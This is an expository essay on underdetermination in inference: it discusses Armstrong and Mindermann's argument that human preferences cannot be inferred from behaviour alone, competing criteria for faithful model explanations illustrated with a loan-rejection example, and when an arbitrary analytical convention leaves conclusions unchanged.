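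The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the difference between the highest achievable total reward and the total a policy earns. They cite a theorem implying that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether a preference for short programs would select the reasonable reading. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program for a pair that fits π into a program for π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A short addition to a program for π also turns it into a program for the indifferent pair, or for a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do. These pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are therefore almost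 as simple as any fitting pair can be. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have similar complexity.

Two pairs of "similar" complexity can still differ greatly in probability. If reversing the signs adds 10 bits to the description, and each extra bit halves the probability, the original pair is 1,024 times as probable as its reversal. But which pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. In a language whose basic operation finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the anti-rational pair may be shorter, and the invariance theorem doesn't rule this out.

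Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for languages that can express the necessary operations briefly. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that this is likely because a description of a realistic planner has to include many details about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. These arguments make a long description plausible, but they don't rule out a short one. The problem of the reversed sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

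### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent pair still does well when the measure of simplicity also counts running time, because its planner never has to evaluate the reward. Limiting the complexity of just the reward or just the planner doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but one could construct others that meet the requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

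Another way to choose between explanations is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the algorithm behind her decision would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if an observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent, and working that out for a human brain is as hard as interpreting a neural network.

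Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. For example, if we assume that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, we can exclude the anti-rational reading. This doesn't exclude the reading on which people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Treating statements such as "I wish I hadn't bought that" as evidence of mistakes excludes that reading too, but these statements are also behaviour, so treating them as sincere requires another assumption. The assumptions needed may be modest and widely accepted, but a preference for simplicity can't supply them.

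### Faithful explanations of scientific models

Scientists who explain a model's predictions often hope to learn how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that inferring how the phenomenon works from an explanation of the model needs a separate justification. Reliability means that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither tests whether the model works as the phenomenon does, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not justify the inference.

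The chain X–Y–Z illustrates Oh and Jin's argument, since the best linear model for predicting Z is the same whether or not Y causes Z. They conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't by itself show how a phenomenon works. It can suggest how the phenomenon might work, but the suggestion counts as a serious hypothesis only if prior theory or evidence from systems with known structure supports it, or if an experiment could test it. Their claim is about causes and mechanisms, and they accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions.

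For explanations of the model itself, the ambiguity may lie in the word "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria apply to explanations that name a set of important features. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when the input contains only those features, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when they are removed.

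Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 90% risk of default because of missed payments, high debt and low income. The lender wants to name one main reason for rejecting the application.

| Reason named | Risk with only this feature | Risk without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| missed payments | 60% | 85% |
| high debt | 50% | 60% |

Missed payments are the better reason by sufficiency, and high debt is the better reason by comprehensiveness. The lender can compute all these numbers exactly and needs no more facts about the model, but it still has to decide which question the explanation should answer.

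Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanatory, institutional and normative considerations can justify choosing one explanation when the data do not. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices but leaves others open. If a notice is meant to show applicants what to change, comprehensiveness seems to fit that purpose better in this example, although it involves removing a feature from the model's input, which is not the same as paying off a debt.

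Developers can also choose which model to build. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It proposes constraining this set during training to obtain interpretable models. When developers choose which of several accurate models to deploy, ease of understanding is a good reason to prefer one, but it doesn't show that the world works the way that model does.

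### When is a convention harmless?

Sometimes an analyst can pick a candidate by convention, without claiming it is true. In the regression example, the two features vary most along the direction (0.71, 0.71), but (−0.71, −0.71) describes the same line. Statisticians often fix the sign arbitrarily. To approximate the observation (1, 2) by a point on this line, an analyst takes its dot product with the direction to get a score, then multiplies the direction by that score. The score is 2.12 with one sign and −2.12 with the other, but the resulting point is (1.5, 1.5) either way, so the convention is harmless here. The sign would matter if someone used the score to rank the observations from low to high, or moved a network's activations along a direction to make its answers more truthful.

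Jiao and colleagues state the general condition that an analyst can answer a question from data only if the answer is an identified quantity. The analyst can therefore test a conventional choice by replacing the chosen candidate with each equivalent one and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it never changes, the choice needs no further defence. Otherwise, the analyst must give another reason for the choice or report the different answers.

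The same convention can pass this test for one use and fail it for another:

| Convention | Harmless for | Not harmless for |
|---|---|---|
| dividing a coefficient equally between two identical columns | predictions while the columns stay identical | predictions after one instrument fails |
| choosing one graph from a Markov equivalence class | predictions from observational data | predicting the result of an intervention |
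| fixing the positive scale of a person's reward function | finding the best action for that person | comparing how strongly two people want something |
| choosing between (p, R) and (−p, −R) | predicting the person's behaviour | helping the person |

An analyst can also avoid choosing an explanation if the conclusion does not depend on the choice. Van Fraassen's standard example of equivalent theories is Newtonian physics with the whole universe either at rest or moving at a constant speed, which no observation can distinguish. One response is to make no claim about absolute motion. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, similarly denies that a list of a theory's observable consequences is a rival account of what lies behind them, since the list is only a weaker claim. An analyst who reports only what all the equivalent causal graphs share is also making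 a weaker claim, not proposing another graph.

An analyst can sometimes settle a decision without determining the quantity it depends on. Jiao and colleagues measure ambiguity by the largest gap between the values implied by equivalent hypotheses. For the effect of Y on Z in the chain, the possible values are 0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.8. If changing Y is worthwhile only when the effect is above 1, the decision is to leave Y alone under either value, and the analyst doesn't need to know which way the arrow points.
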